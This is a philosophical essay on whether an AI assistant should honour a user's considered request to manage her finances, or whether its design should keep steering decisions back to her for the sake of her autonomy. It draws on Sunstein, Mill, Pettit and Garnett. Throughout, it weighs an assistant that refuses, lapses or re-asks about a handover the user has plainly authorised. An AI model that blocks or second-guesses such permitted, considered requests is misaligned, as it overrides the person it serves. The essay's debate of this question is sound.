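# Is It Self-Defeating to Nudge People into Keeping Their Autonomy?

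## A person asks an assistant to take over their decisions

An AI assistant that can act can make decisions for its user, such as which bills to pay first, where to invest and what to buy. Some users will ask it to do so. Its builders can let it carry out the request, or they can design it so that decisions tend to stay with the user. One reason for the second design is to protect the user's autonomy, which for now can mean running one's own life. But asking someone else to decide can be a way of running one's own life, and if so, a design that resists the request seems to override the autonomy its builders wanted to protect. The problem belongs to an old debate about paternalism, which goes back at least to John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), and to a newer one about nudges, the small changes in presentation that governments, employers and companies use to influence what people choose.

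Suppose Lena has a salary, some savings and an assistant with access to her accounts. The assistant could manage her money for a year, choosing her investments, paying her bills, and deciding which charities to give to and how much. She could cancel at any time.

Three versions of the case differ only in what Lena has said. In the silent version, she connects her accounts and says nothing about who decides. In the tired version, late on a bad evening with a letter from the bank in front of her, she tells the assistant to just deal with all of it from now on. In the considered version, she spends a week reading how the assistant would invest, working out what a poor year would cost her and talking it over with her sister. She then asks the assistant to take over, explaining that she has managed her money competently for ten years without enjoying it, expects the assistant to do at least as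 well, and wants the evenings for the choir she runs. She would give the same answer if asked again a month later.

Lena is the assistant's principal, the person it acts for. She asks for a handover, in which the assistant takes over decisions she would otherwise make herself. She makes a considered request only in the last version. A considered request is one that a person makes with the relevant knowledge and after reflection, and would stand by if asked again.

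Companies already sell much of what Lena wants. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that the American brokerage had opened trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers. Customers can tell an agent in plain English to make a single purchase or to follow a standing strategy that runs overnight. More than 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for agents through an earlier, more technical version. Investment is only one part of Lena's request, and nobody knows how many of the 29 million will use the agents, but her request is ordinary by now.

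### What the assistant can do

The simplest response is to comply. From Monday the assistant pays, invests and gives for Lena, and she reads the monthly statement if she wants to.

The assistant can also keep the decisions with Lena by default, so that they stay with her if she says nothing. If she hasn't asked it to take over, it prepares everything (the electricity bill with the amount filled in, a shortlist of charities with a note on each) and waits for her to choose, though she could put it in charge with one sentence. An explicit request leaves less room for defaults, but the assistant might still take over only the bills and keep bringing her the investments and gifts until she says she meant those too. Or the handover might lapse every month unless she renews it.

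The assistant can ask her once, perhaps the next morning, whether she really wants to hand over her decisions. Or it can ask her to confirm every payment and trade, but then the handover is not complete, because she still approves each one.

Finally, the assistant can refuse to make some or all of the decisions. It might agree to pay the bills but decline to choose the charities.

Products on the market already differ along these lines. Robinhood's customers can set limits on how much an agent trades, and they can require it to seek final approval before each transaction, but Roberts describes that approval step as something users opt for. A customer who leaves it alone gets an agent that acts. The Canadian firm Wealthsimple chose the opposite arrangement for Penny, the assistant it announced in November 2026. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Wealthsimple launches AI banking assistant that can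 help move money, place trades* (2026), Penny can line up a transfer, an invoice or a trade, but completes none of them without the client's confirmation. Jordan Deutsch, a director of software development at the company, called hitting send "an action that the user alone can take." As the company describes the rule, it has no exceptions, so a client with Lena's considered request could not get a full handover from Penny. (The company also plans to let clients connect outside tools such as ChatGPT or Claude by early 2027, with whatever level of access the client grants.)

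Meta's personal agent, Muse, sits somewhere between the two. In *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta promises that each person decides how much access the agent gets. But Lena could give an assistant access to everything and still want to make every decision herself, so the approval rules matter more to her question. A component named Sentinel allows each action that Muse proposes, blocks it, or sends it to the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Sensitive actions need approval, while lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised go ahead. Meta's executives said Muse doesn't ask about everything because people who face too many requests start approving them by reflex. They were worried about safety, but the same reasoning applies to Lena's decisions. If she taps "approve" forty times a month without reading, she is making those decisions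 only in a very limited sense.

### Nudges, defaults and paternalism

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave "nudge" its technical meaning, which is a change in how options are presented that predictably alters what people choose, without removing any option or making it difficult or expensive to choose. Putting fruit at eye level in a canteen is a nudge, but banning cake is not, because it removes an option. Choice architecture is the broader term for how someone has arranged the options, including their order, their wording, and what happens if a person does nothing.

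Retirement saving is the standard example. In the traditional American workplace plan, an employee has to sign up. Under automatic enrolment, the employer signs everyone up, usually at between 3% and 6% of pay, and anyone may change the rate or leave. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 25 years of their own research on such plans in *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*. At one large company, automatic enrolment raised participation among employees with 3 to 15 months' service from 37% to 86%. Nearly two-thirds of those enrolled automatically had changed nothing when the researchers looked.

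The long-run effect is much smaller. In *Smaller than We Thought*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) compared 62,430 people hired by nine firms in the year after the firms introduced automatic saving policies with 55,937 hired in the year before. They counted what remained after people changed jobs, forfeited employer contributions and cashed out their accounts, and they allowed for the earlier hires catching up on their own. Saving rose by 0.6 percentage points of income, compared with the 2.6 that a simple extrapolation from the methods of earlier studies would have given. They acknowledge that nine firms is a small sample. Still, a default can have a very large effect on what people do in their first months and a modest one on where they end up, which matters for anyone who hopes a default will keep Lena deciding.

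Active choice, as Beshears and colleagues call it, is closer than a default to what an assistant does when it asks. The employer sets a deadline and requires every employee to state a savings rate. At a company that later switched to ordinary sign-up, participation in the third month of employment had been 28 percentage points higher under active choice. That suggests many people wanted to save and kept putting it off. An older survey by the same group also suggests this. Of the employees surveyed at a large firm, 68% felt they were saving too little and 24% planned to save more soon, but only 3% followed through.

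This example differs from Lena's case in two ways. Automatic enrolment spares people a decision, whereas a default that keeps Lena in charge returns decisions to her. The savers also said they wanted the result that the nudge produced. Sunstein uses this as the test of a good nudge in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, where he says it should leave people better off "as judged by themselves." In the considered version, Lena has already judged that she would be better off without the decisions.

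A nudge of this kind is paternalistic in the broad sense that Sunstein uses. In this sense, paternalism is interfering with or influencing someone's choice for their own good, because one does not trust their judgement to secure it. Sunstein counts nudges as paternalistic because they may make up for missing information or a bias, and as libertarian because people stay free to choose otherwise. In the encyclopedia entry *Paternalism*, Grill (2012) explains that the usual philosophical definitions are narrower. They count an act as paternalistic only if it interferes with a person without their consent and for their own good. Many also require that whoever interferes feels superior in some way. An influence that does not interfere is then merely benevolent, though Grill thinks a nudge moves back towards paternalism once it puts burdens on the option it disfavours. Gerald Dworkin's conditions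 in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also begin with interference and lack of consent, and they cover omissions as well as acts. So an assistant that refuses Lena's request could be paternalistic under Dworkin's conditions, even though it only declines to act.

Someone who manages Lena's money because she asked them to is not treating her paternalistically, however many decisions they make for her. Grill gives the similar example of a person who lets a professional manage their finances and can normally withdraw that consent at any time. If there is paternalism in Lena's case, it lies in the responses that leave her with more to decide.

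How much paternalism is involved depends on the version of the case. When Lena has said nothing, the builders have to choose some starting point, and neither option overrides a wish she has expressed. Sunstein replies to people who reject nudging altogether that every website has a design. If she asked in a tired moment, checking with her the next morning falls under what philosophers call soft paternalism. This covers interference with choices that are not voluntary enough to be a person's own and, on some accounts, interference meant to find out whether they are. Few people would object to the question. The case is harder if she has thought her request through, because resisting a choice one knows is sufficiently voluntary is hard paternalism, which liberals since Mill have mostly regarded as wrong unless something special excuses it.

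Whether a design is paternalistic depends partly on the reason for it. Grill points out that a ban on drunk driving protects the driver, which is a paternalistic reason, and other road users, which is not. A confirmation step before every transfer also has both kinds of reason. A bank may want it to stop fraud, catch an agent's mistakes or limit its own liability, and society may have an interest in people continuing to make decisions. None of those reasons depends on distrusting Lena's judgement about her own life, so the same button could be paternalistic at one company and not at another. Lena's case is unusual because the assistant's builders want her to keep deciding for the sake of her autonomy, rather than her wealth or safety.

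### Three things "autonomy" can mean

In everyday use, "autonomy" has at least three meanings. It can mean having the final say over one's own affairs. It can mean living by one's own commitments, so that one's life reflects what one cares about. It can also mean being able to decide well, by understanding the options, weighing them and reaching a view.

The literature on nudging also uses "autonomy" in several senses. *How autonomy is understood in discussions on the ethics of nudging* (Vugts, van den Hoven and colleagues, 2018) sorts 280 remarks about autonomy from 33 articles into three conceptions, which are freedom of choice (the options available and the setting in which people choose), self-constitution (a person's identity and self-chosen goals) and agency (the capacity to deliberate and determine what to choose). The last two closely match the everyday senses. Freedom of choice matches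 them less closely, since a person can have plenty of options while somebody else makes the final decision.

Writers who agree about the facts can reach opposite verdicts because they use the same word in different senses. In *On the Ethics of Public Nudging* (2015), Christian Schubert argued that nudges hardly compromise autonomy, properly understood, but do risk undermining agency, by which he meant the ability to engage in creative self-constitution over time. His definition combines two things that Vugts and colleagues separate, so a reader who took "agency" in their sense would misread his conclusion.

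The senses of autonomy give different answers in Lena's case. If autonomy means having the final say, the assistant should do as she asks, because the decision to delegate was hers. If it means living by one's commitments, the answer may vary within her request. Paying the electricity bill expresses nothing about her, so she loses nothing she cares about by handing it over. But choosing whom to help may be one of the few ways she uses her money to act on her convictions, and a year of charitable gifts that somebody else picked might not feel like hers, however sensible each one was. The philosopher David Enoch has built an account of autonomy on this difference between having the say and living by one's commitments. If autonomy means deciding well, there is some case for keeping her in practice, because a person who makes no financial decisions for a year may get worse at them, though that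 is an empirical question.

A builder's claim that a default protects Lena's autonomy is incomplete, because the default might preserve her skill with money while frustrating her say over how she spends her evenings. Sunstein thinks that people can choose whether to choose, and that others should be inclined to respect the preference of someone who would rather not. He adds that respecting it is the opposite of paternalism. On this view, a builder has little room to resist Lena's considered request for the sake of her autonomy.

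## The argument that the steering defeats itself

Sunstein (2017), in *Requiring choice is a form of paternalism*, argued that making people choose for themselves, which critics of nudges often see as a clean alternative, is often paternalistic too. An employer might, for example, require new employees to pick a health plan instead of picking one for them. Some people would rather not choose, and an institution that makes them choose because it thinks choosing is good for them overrides that preference. Sunstein called this choice-requiring paternalism. If Lena's assistant keeps bringing decisions back to her because its builders think she ought to make them, the builders are doing much the same.

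### Choosing not to choose

Sunstein lists ordinary reasons for leaving a decision to somebody else. People may lack information, expertise or time. Some dislike choosing, and some find the subject painful, as with organ donation or care at the end of life. Whoever picks a pension fund is also responsible for the choice and may regret it, so choosing can be a burden even to people who are good at it. People often pay others a good deal to take this on. Lena's reasons, her evenings and her lack of enjoyment, are on the list, though she doesn't doubt her competence.

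In a longer version of the paper, *Requiring Active Choosing is a Form of Paternalism* (2014), Sunstein distinguishes choosing not to choose from simply not choosing. Someone who procrastinates, or who wants to keep her options open, hasn't picked anyone else to decide for her. Lena has merely not chosen in the silent version of the case, but has chosen not to choose in the considered version. Sunstein thinks, though, that we can sometimes infer that a silent person would rather not choose and would say so if asked.

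Opponents of paternalism usually object to it on grounds of welfare or autonomy, and Sunstein thinks both objections protect the choice to let someone else decide. The welfare objection, which comes from Mill, is that people generally know their own interests better than outsiders, who have to rely on general presumptions that may not fit the case. Sunstein imagines Jones, who expects to pick a bad retirement plan and would rather a specialist picked it, and Smith, who is very busy and wants to think about more important things than health insurance. If Jones and Smith are generally the best judges of their own interests, they are presumably the best judges of whether to spend time on these decisions.

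The autonomy objection holds that people are entitled to go their own way even if they go wrong, and that stopping them insults their dignity. Sunstein gives the example of Winston, who decides to let someone else handle his insurance or his credit cards, and asks whether an institution that refuses to go along with this honours Winston's dignity or insults it. Sunstein writes that it is "at least plausible" that respect for autonomy includes respect for people's decisions about whether and when to choose.

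The argument depends on the case against paternalism, which Sunstein says he isn't endorsing. He only points out that it applies to people who require choice as much as to people who forbid it. Readers unpersuaded by that case have no new reason to accept it here. But builders who want to protect Lena's autonomy already grant that autonomy matters, so they can't easily dismiss the half of the argument that rests on it.

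Sunstein accepts that the choice not to choose could be a mistake. An investor who has just lost money may give up choosing because she gives the loss too much weight, and a person may notice the effort of learning about investments more than the benefit, which comes years later. These errors might justify making people choose, on welfare grounds. Sunstein replies that opponents of paternalism normally answer such errors with better information, and he sees no general reason to expect this choice to go wrong more often than others. He adds that because people tend to be overconfident, those who decide to leave a matter to someone else might be unusually likely to be right. That seems a fair reply for a pension plan or a set of privacy settings, the sort of decision he mostly discusses. It fits Lena's request less well, because her request covers a year of decisions of several kinds, and a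 mistake about the handover would affect all of them until she cancelled.

Sunstein favours a compromise he calls simplified active choosing. The institution asks people whether they want to choose, and anyone who doesn't can take a default. A phone company might ask a new customer whether she wants to go through the settings herself or use the ones that suit most people. Sunstein counts this as libertarian paternalism because she keeps her liberty either way. He finds it an attractive form because asking her also avoids much of the pressure of a default set without asking.

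Compulsory choosing has no such exit, because the institution rejects a person's choice not to choose. That is why Sunstein classes it as non-libertarian paternalism, and in the longer version he calls it a form of coercion. He adds that it may be the right form where people need to learn and to develop preferences of their own, at least if choosing doesn't lead them into more or larger errors. Governments rarely punish people for not choosing, although Australia and Belgium have penalised people who don't vote. Much more often an institution makes the choice a condition of something else. For example, an employer may require people to pick a retirement plan before they start a job, and the pressure then depends on how badly they need the job. Wealthsimple's confirmation rule for Penny works similarly. A client who won't confirm doesn't get the transfer, but the pressure is mild as long as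 she can take her money to a firm with a different rule.

Sunstein admits that his compromise doesn't suit everyone, because people who don't want to choose still have to decide whether they will. Answering one question is a small burden, but Lena has already answered it in some detail, and an assistant that asks again every month treats her answer as provisional, however politely it asks.

He allows one exception on grounds of autonomy, where a choice not to choose may amount to an alienation of freedom. The extreme case is someone who agrees to become a slave, and he thinks the exception might extend to central matters such as religious conviction or the choice of a spouse. He doesn't think it supports a general objection to letting people hand over decisions. Lena's case is very different from slavery, because she hands over only the management of her money, for a year, and can cancel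 on any day.

### The charge against the builders

Most of Sunstein's institutions make people choose because they think it will leave them better off. He does discuss people who value choosing for what it does to character, because it builds independence, self-sufficiency and initiative. He calls this a kind of liberal perfectionism, the view that a government may encourage good traits in its citizens because it is better for them to have those traits, and he finds it in Mill's own defence of liberty. The builders of Lena's assistant are close to this position, but they describe what they want as her autonomy. That exposes them to a charge that doesn't apply to an employer who only wants its staff to retire with enough money:

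1. The assistant resists Lena's request for the sake of her autonomy.
2. Her request is considered, and so it is an exercise of her autonomy.
3. To respect people's autonomy is to act on their considered exercises of it.
4. The default gets round her request instead of giving her reasons against it.

So the builders, through the assistant, fail to respect the very thing they are trying to protect.

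Premise 1 is about the builders' reason, and it is false if they only want to prevent fraud or limit their liability. Sunstein gives another such reason in his longer paper. He wrote in 2014 that there is a good argument that the main reason to make shoppers choose is that no algorithm reliably predicts what they want, so their consent guards against mistaken purchases. He allowed that sellers might buy things on people's behalf once the technology became reliable. If builders ask Lena to confirm each payment for this reason, their reason weakens as the assistant improves. If they want her to decide for the sake of her autonomy, a better assistant doesn't weaken their reason and might even strengthen it, since she will be tempted to leave more decisions to it.

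Premise 2 holds only in the considered version. In the silent version Lena made no request, and in the tired version she made one she might not stand by in the morning. One could also grant that she thought the matter through for a week but deny that she exercised her autonomy, because she gave some of it away, which is Sunstein's exception again.

Premise 3 is too strong if read literally. A neighbour who declines to manage Lena's money because he is busy doesn't disrespect her, however carefully she thought before asking. The charge needs the narrower premise that if somebody's only reason for refusing is Lena's autonomy, her considered request should settle what her autonomy calls for. This is much more plausible, because it would be odd for the builders to claim to know better than she does what running her own life involves. Still, people who think autonomy includes the ability to decide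 well can reject it, since granting even a considered request may erode that ability.

Premise 4 depends on which response the builders have chosen. Lena's sister may argue at length that the handover is a bad idea without disrespecting her. Getting round a request is different, because it changes what happens without giving the person anything to think about. Suppose the handover lapses at the end of each month and in March Lena forgets to renew it. The decisions come back to her, although she has heard no argument and has not changed her mind. An assistant that told her once what it thought she might lose, and then did as she asked, would not be getting round her request. An open refusal doesn't get round it either, since Lena knows she has been refused and can look for another assistant. But a refusal still leaves her request undone, so the charge against it can rest on premises 1 to 3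 alone.

### Honouring autonomy and promoting it

Suppose all four premises are true. The builders then have a conflict on their hands, because they care about Lena's autonomy and their design disregards an exercise of it. That is a reason against the design. But people quite often act against a value for its own sake without contradicting themselves. An undercover reporter might deceive a few salespeople in order to expose a firm that deceives thousands of customers. Some people think this is wrong, but few would say that the reporter is confused. To show that the builders are incoherent, and not merely in a difficult position, a critic needs a further premise:

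5. Nobody may promote a value by a means that fails to honour it.

If that is true, a proper regard for autonomy rules out the design, even though the builders justify it by appealing to Lena's autonomy.

The distinction comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit (1991), who asked in *Consequentialism* how people should respond to something they think valuable. They can honour it in their own conduct, or promote it by acting so that there is more of it overall. One of his examples is a liberal government that faces a group agitating for a return to authoritarian rule, with a real chance of success. The government honours liberty if it lets the group organise like any other, but it may ban the group if it aims to promote liberty, because the ban would leave more liberty in the end despite interfering with some people's. Consequentialists think promoting is the right response to every value,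 and that people should honour a value only so far as this helps promote it. Their opponents think people should honour at least some values even when less of the value results.

Pettit (2000), in *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability*, draws the same contrast between a pacifist who refuses to fight, whatever the effect on the amount of violence in the world, and one who would fight a war to end all wars. He notes that the Quakers and Bertrand Russell both opposed the First World War but disagreed about the Second. One can think that either the Quakers or Russell were badly wrong about the Second without finding a contradiction in either position.

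Builders who steer Lena promote her autonomy by setting aside one exercise of it so that she will exercise it more, or better, over the following year. Premise 5 forbids this without exception, which is more than many opponents of consequentialism would claim. Deontologists hold that some restrictions on what we may do apply even when breaking them would produce more good. According to the handbook chapter *Deontology*, some deontologists regard these restrictions as absolute, while others think we may sometimes break them, especially when that is the only way to avoid a catastrophe. If we may sometimes break even the restriction on killing, a critic has to explain why we could never break a restriction on monthly renewal notices.

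#### The parallel with rights

The obvious support for premise 5 comes from the ethics of rights, particularly Robert Nozick's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* describes a case in which W is about to kill three people and A can prevent it only by killing a fourth, B. On Nozick's view A may not do it, although one killing is in some sense less bad than three. B's right limits what A may do to B, even when violating it would reduce the total number of violations. Consequentialists have found this paradoxical, because if violating rights is so bad, it seems that A should commit one violation to prevent three. Nozick's defenders answer that the paradox arises only if one assumes that killing is wrong because its results are bad, which they deny.

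The builders' case has the same structure, since they disregard one considered choice to preserve many later ones. But Nozick's reason for forbidding the trade doesn't carry over easily. He started from the fact that people are separate. A person may accept a burden now for a greater benefit to herself later, but there is no larger being, made up of all of us, that could sensibly accept B's death for the sake of the other three. Lena, however, both bears the burden and is meant to benefit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Nozick himself recognised that an argument against sacrificing one person for another doesn't by itself prohibit paternalism, because paternalism involves no such sacrifice.

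A critic can repair the argument, though. In Nozick's example, the individual chooses to bear a cost now for a benefit later. Lena has already weighed her evenings against whatever she might lose by not deciding, and the builders want to redo that weighing for her. The objection to the steering would then be that this trade-off within her own life is hers to make. This is a good argument, but it depends on Lena having the final say over her life, so it won't persuade anyone who understands autonomy mainly as the ability to decide well.

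Builders design for many people at once, which can make the parallel closer. Suppose they impose a monthly renewal on everybody because most users who hand over their decisions do it in a tired moment and would regret it. Lena then bears a burden for the sake of other people, so the separateness of persons matters again. Her burden is small, far smaller than B's, but the steering no longer trades only her own choices against each other.

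#### How firm the premise is

Pettit has argued against people who would honour some values and promote others. In the 1991 chapter he observes that nearly everyone wants to promote prosperity, personal hygiene and the safety of nuclear installations, and complains that his opponents rarely explain why loyalty or respect should be so different. Someone who relies on premise 5 for autonomy but approves of undercover reporters owes such an explanation. One possible answer is that autonomy always belongs to a particular person, who can object to what others do in its name.

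Pettit adds a harder problem in the paper from 2000. If builders think they should honour Lena's request because anyone in their place should, they have a reason to want everyone in their place to honour such requests. In unlucky circumstances the best way to bring that about may be to break the rule themselves, for example by steering their own users for a year to force a change in the law on how every company treats its customers. To refuse even then, they have to hold that the rightness of honouring such requests gives each builder a reason to honour them but gives other people no reason to want that builder to do so. Pettit thinks this drawback is substantial and unavoidable, though he doesn't call it decisive, and many deontologists would accept it. The *Deontology* chapter describes morality this way when it says that I should look after my children and you should look after yours,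 so that we have distinct aims, whereas a consequentialist might neglect his own children if that led to more parental care overall.

Pettit mentions that some non-consequentialists ask people to honour a value over the course of their lives, while stricter ones ask them to honour it at every moment, even if they end up honouring it less. Builders who disregard Lena's request now to respect more of her decisions later might satisfy the looser demand, but premise 5 depends on the stricter one.

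Consequentialists still face the complaint about respect. Pettit (2024) argues in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited* that the consequences of an act include what it gives another person because of the attitude behind it, such as the respect I show you when I act from a respectful attitude. If he is right, builders who care only about results must still count the disrespect to Lena among the results of their design. This gives them a reason against steering that doesn't depend on premise 5, although other results may outweigh it.

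### Four meanings of "self-defeating"

Calling the builders' steering self-defeating could mean that their aim contradicts itself, that the steering produces less autonomy than compliance would, that it disrespects the value they are pursuing, or that it insults Lena. A critic who has established one of these can easily write as if the others followed.

An aim contradicts itself if no possible outcome would satisfy it. Sunstein says in both versions of his paper that choice-requiring paternalism is "no oxymoron", and he is right about the usual aim, since an institution can make people choose when they would rather not. If Lena's builders want her to go on choosing her own investments, they could succeed. But if they wanted her to make every decision about her own life, including who manages her money, they could not succeed once she decided that the assistant should manage it. They could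 respect that decision or have her choose the investments, but not both. To establish a contradiction, a critic has to show that the builders' aim covers both her investment choices and her decision about who makes them. A slogan such as "keep users in control" covers both, and a company that means it literally has promised something it can't deliver to Lena.

Failure in result is an empirical matter. The critic has to show that people whose assistants steer them end up with less autonomy than similar people whose assistants comply, and has to specify the sense of autonomy being measured. Lena might approve everything without reading it, or switch to a less careful product that asks no questions. Pettit's 1991 chapter suggests a subtler way steering could fail. A parent lets a teenage daughter choose her own clothes so that she will develop a sense of independence. If the parent then monitors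 and moderates this freedom, and the daughter can tell, the parent undermines the independence it was meant to develop. Lena too might stop treating decisions as her own once she noticed that the assistant was returning them to her to improve her.

These are guesses until somebody measures the effect, and a disappointing result wouldn't be enough to show that the steering defeats itself. The long-run effect of automatic enrolment was disappointing, but it did raise saving, so nobody would call it self-defeating. A bad result for Lena wouldn't settle the matter for the builders either, because they could point out that the same default helped most of the people who had never thought about a handover. The steering may also succeed in one sense of autonomy and fail in another.

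If premises 1 to 4 are true, the steering disrespects the value it pursues whatever the results, even if Lena becomes a better investor and thanks the company for it. How serious this is depends on how much the default holds her back. If she can put the assistant in charge of everything with one more sentence, the builders have delayed her by a few seconds, but if the handover keeps lapsing, they have overridden her every month. In either case the disrespect gives them a reason to change the design, but showing that they must not keep it also requires premise 5 or something close to it.

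Whether the steering insults Lena depends on what the builders think of her, or on what their treatment of her conveys. Fox (2019), in *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?*, agrees with those who locate the wrong of paternalism in the paternalist's motives rather than in effects such as restricted freedom. On this view, the critic needs evidence of why the builders chose the design. Either the insult or the disrespect for autonomy can occur without the other. An assistant might ask Lena in a patronising tone whether she is sure she understands, then carry out her request in full. She would get her handover but still have a reason to feel insulted. Conversely, the builders might think highly of Lena's judgement about money but send decisions back to her anyway, because they believe everyone should manage their own affairs. They would be overriding her view of how to live without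 thinking poorly of her as an investor.

Acting on a low opinion of people may not insult them. The philosopher Jonathan Quong has argued that paternalists wrong people by acting on a negative judgement of their ability to reason or carry out their plans, which denies them equal moral status. *Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) replies that a state doesn't diminish anyone's status by acting on such a judgement when the judgement is justified. Because a general law doesn't single people out, it also carries less risk of stigma and avoids the awkward relationship of one person managing another. However, the article warns that paternalistic policies may still give citizens reason to worry that policy-makers look down on them.

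A default that applies to every new customer is like a general law in that it expresses no view of Lena in particular, though a software company, unlike a state, has no electorate to answer to. But if the assistant still treats her the same way after she has explained her reasons, she can reasonably suspect that its builders didn't think anyone could ask for this with a clear head.

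## Whether people can freely choose to stop choosing

Premise 2 of the charge is that Lena exercises her autonomy when she asks the assistant to take over, and premise 3 is that anyone who cares about her autonomy should do what she asks. Both premises look less secure when a person chooses to have less say. Sunstein allowed an exception for choices by which people give up their freedom. His extreme case was agreeing to become a slave, an example Mill made famous.

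### Mill on selling oneself into slavery

Mill discusses the case in the last chapter of *On Liberty*, where he asks which promises the law should enforce. He thinks people should generally keep their promises, but the law sometimes releases them from one that would injure them. In England, as in most countries he regarded as civilised, a contract to sell oneself as a slave was void. Mill approved, but he had spent most of the book arguing against protecting adults from themselves, so he needed a reason that wouldn't undermine that argument.

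Mill starts from the reason for leaving people alone. A voluntary choice is evidence that the person finds what they chose desirable, or at least endurable, and people generally do best when they pursue their own good in their own way. A man who sells himself into slavery makes one free choice and gives up all later ones. Since he can't leave, his staying is no evidence that he can bear it. He also defeats the purpose of letting him dispose of his own life. Mill concludes that nobody can appeal to liberty to claim a right to be "free not to be free."

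Mill argues that other people needn't enforce a man's sale of himself into slavery, but he doesn't claim that the man was confused or that the sale was involuntary. Garnett makes a similar point in *Ghost-Written Lives* about someone who believes he ought to sell himself into servitude tomorrow. He may not govern himself for long, but that is no reason to doubt that he governs himself today. So the slavery case threatens premise 3 but not premise 2, because it is a voluntary choice that respect for liberty doesn't oblige anyone to uphold.

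Mill's argument doesn't count against a man serving a master if he can leave whenever he likes. If he stays, that is evidence in favour of the arrangement.

Mill thought his reasons applied far beyond slavery. He wanted people to be able to withdraw from almost any engagement, except perhaps those about money or money's worth. He cited Wilhelm von Humboldt, who held that contracts for personal services should never bind anyone beyond a limited time. Mill found Humboldt's reasoning too simple, because someone who encourages others to build their plans on a promise takes on moral obligations to them. He also wrote that ordinary life continually requires us to accept limits on our freedom, which he distinguished from giving it up.

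Lena's limited handover falls well short of what worried Mill, and nobody else depends on her continuing it. If his reasoning applies to her case, it concerns how easily she can leave. Each month that she keeps the assistant in charge is some evidence that the arrangement suits her, but weak evidence if she has forgotten about it or if cancelling takes an afternoon on the phone. Some of the assistant's decisions could also outlast the handover. If it buys her an annuity, she will still own the annuity after she dismisses the assistant. A builder persuaded by Mill would therefore accept the handover, but make cancelling easy and have the assistant check with her before committing her to anything she can't undo.

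Mill also thought that citizens should often do a job themselves, even where officials would do it better, as a means to their own "mental education". His examples include jury service and philanthropic work by voluntary associations. This argument might appeal to builders who want Lena to keep choosing her charities, but Mill says it concerns development, not liberty. He offers it as a reason for governments not to take work away from people, and he isn't discussing someone who has asked for help.

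Critics have called Mill inconsistent for banning slavery contracts while opposing paternalism. Fuchs (2001), in *Autonomy, Slavery, and Mill's Critique of Paternalism*, replies that Mill is a consistent utilitarian who links autonomy to utility and uses the idea of autonomy in at least three senses. If he is right, how far the ban extends should depend on how much a person stands to lose, and Lena does not stand to lose very much. Defenders of paternalism, including Gerald Dworkin, have since made the slavery contract a stock analogy, but anyone who applies it to Lena has to say what in her case corresponds to selling oneself into slavery.

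### The Deferential Wife

Slavery is an extreme case partly because the slave can't leave. In 1973 the philosopher Thomas Hill described a woman with a different problem, the Deferential Wife. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants, and moves to a new city for his career, counting her own friendships as insignificant. She doesn't do this in exchange for concessions on other matters. She rarely forms interests or ideals of her own, ranks them below his when she does, and is glad and proud to live this way.

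Knutzen (2020) stresses in *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy* that the deferential wife is not under anyone's legal power and that her subservience is voluntary. On Gerald Dworkin's view she can be autonomous so long as she freely chooses her role, while Paul Benson and Andrea Westlund think her subservience is itself a defect in her autonomy. Garnett also assumes that her husband doesn't threaten her, that divorce wouldn't ruin her, and that she isn't making the best of bad options. He admits that this is unrealistic, since many women enter unequal marriages because social norms leave them few good alternatives. The assumptions let him ask whether deference reduces a person's autonomy even when nothing external forces it on her.

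Many people feel that it does. Garnett argues that the usual theories of autonomy can't explain why, because they face a dilemma.

Most theories of autonomy hold that people govern themselves when their real self is in charge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes this as living by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own and that don't result from manipulation or distortion. Harry Frankfurt's example, which Knutzen discusses, involves two drug addicts who both want the drug. One is content to want it, while the other wishes he didn't, so his desire is alien to him. A theory of this kind can explain what is wrong with the unwilling addict, but it can't explain the Deferential Wife's case in the same way. She may endorse her deference on reflection, count it among her most basic values, and have acquired it from the same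 upbringing that gave her all the others. Garnett calls this the problem of the plastic self. People vary so much that almost any attitude, including deference, could belong to somebody's deepest self.

Some philosophers accept this result. They can add, as a note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does, that people in diverse societies disagree deeply about the worth of a life of obedience, and that such theories set strict conditions for what counts as endorsing one's values. Many actual deferential wives probably do not meet these conditions, but Garnett's example is designed to meet them.

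Other theorists look at the content of her values. They say she has false beliefs, perhaps about the relative standing of men and women, and that someone guided by false beliefs isn't responding to the reasons she really has. But getting things right seems to be a different good from running one's own life. *Autonomy and Orthonomy* explains that the word for it, "orthonomy", replaces the Greek for "self" with the Greek for "correct". A country can govern itself badly and still be self-governing, and Garnett asks why people should be different. He says anyone who takes this view has to show how a defect in what a person values amounts to a failure of self-government, which he calls the intension problem.

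Sonya Charles tries to answer the dilemma by counting only false beliefs that lead to subordination and perpetuate oppression. Garnett objects that a belief which will reduce my self-determination later doesn't show that I lack self-determination now. Knutzen, who defends a theory of this general type, would find the dilemma less troubling. On Knutzen's view, autonomy centres on the capacity to discern and pursue what really matters, and being true to oneself is secondary.

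Builders who deny that Lena's request is autonomous face the same dilemma. They could say that it doesn't express who she really is, but she has ten years' experience of the task, thought about the request for a week, and would make it again in a month. Or they could say that she cares about the wrong things, because an adult ought to want to manage her own affairs. That may be true, but it is an opinion about how to live, and the builders need a further argument to show that her autonomy depends on it.

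### Being ruled by another person's wishes

Garnett avoids the dilemma by starting from an idea he finds in Marina Oshana's work, that ruling oneself means, at least in part, not being ruled by others. He then asks how the Deferential Wife's husband rules her without coercing her.

Garnett defines deferring to someone as being disposed to treat the fact that they want something, whatever it is, as an especially weighty reason in itself to bring it about. For example, a woman who defers to a man when she draws up a guest list invites certain people because he wants them there, not because he has helped her see that they are good company. If he had wanted different people, she would have had an equally strong reason to invite them. The reason has to be especially weighty because, according to some moral theories, we should give a little weight to everyone's preferences, and doing that is hardly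 subservient.

Similarly, a robber's threat gives his victim a strong reason to do whatever the robber wants, whether that is handing over his money or standing on one leg. The Deferential Wife hasn't been threatened, but she gives her husband's wishes the same kind of authority, so Garnett describes internalised deference as the internal aspect of coercion without the external one. He can therefore explain her loss of autonomy by the relation that her attitude creates between her and her husband, without claiming that her values are false or that they aren't really hers.

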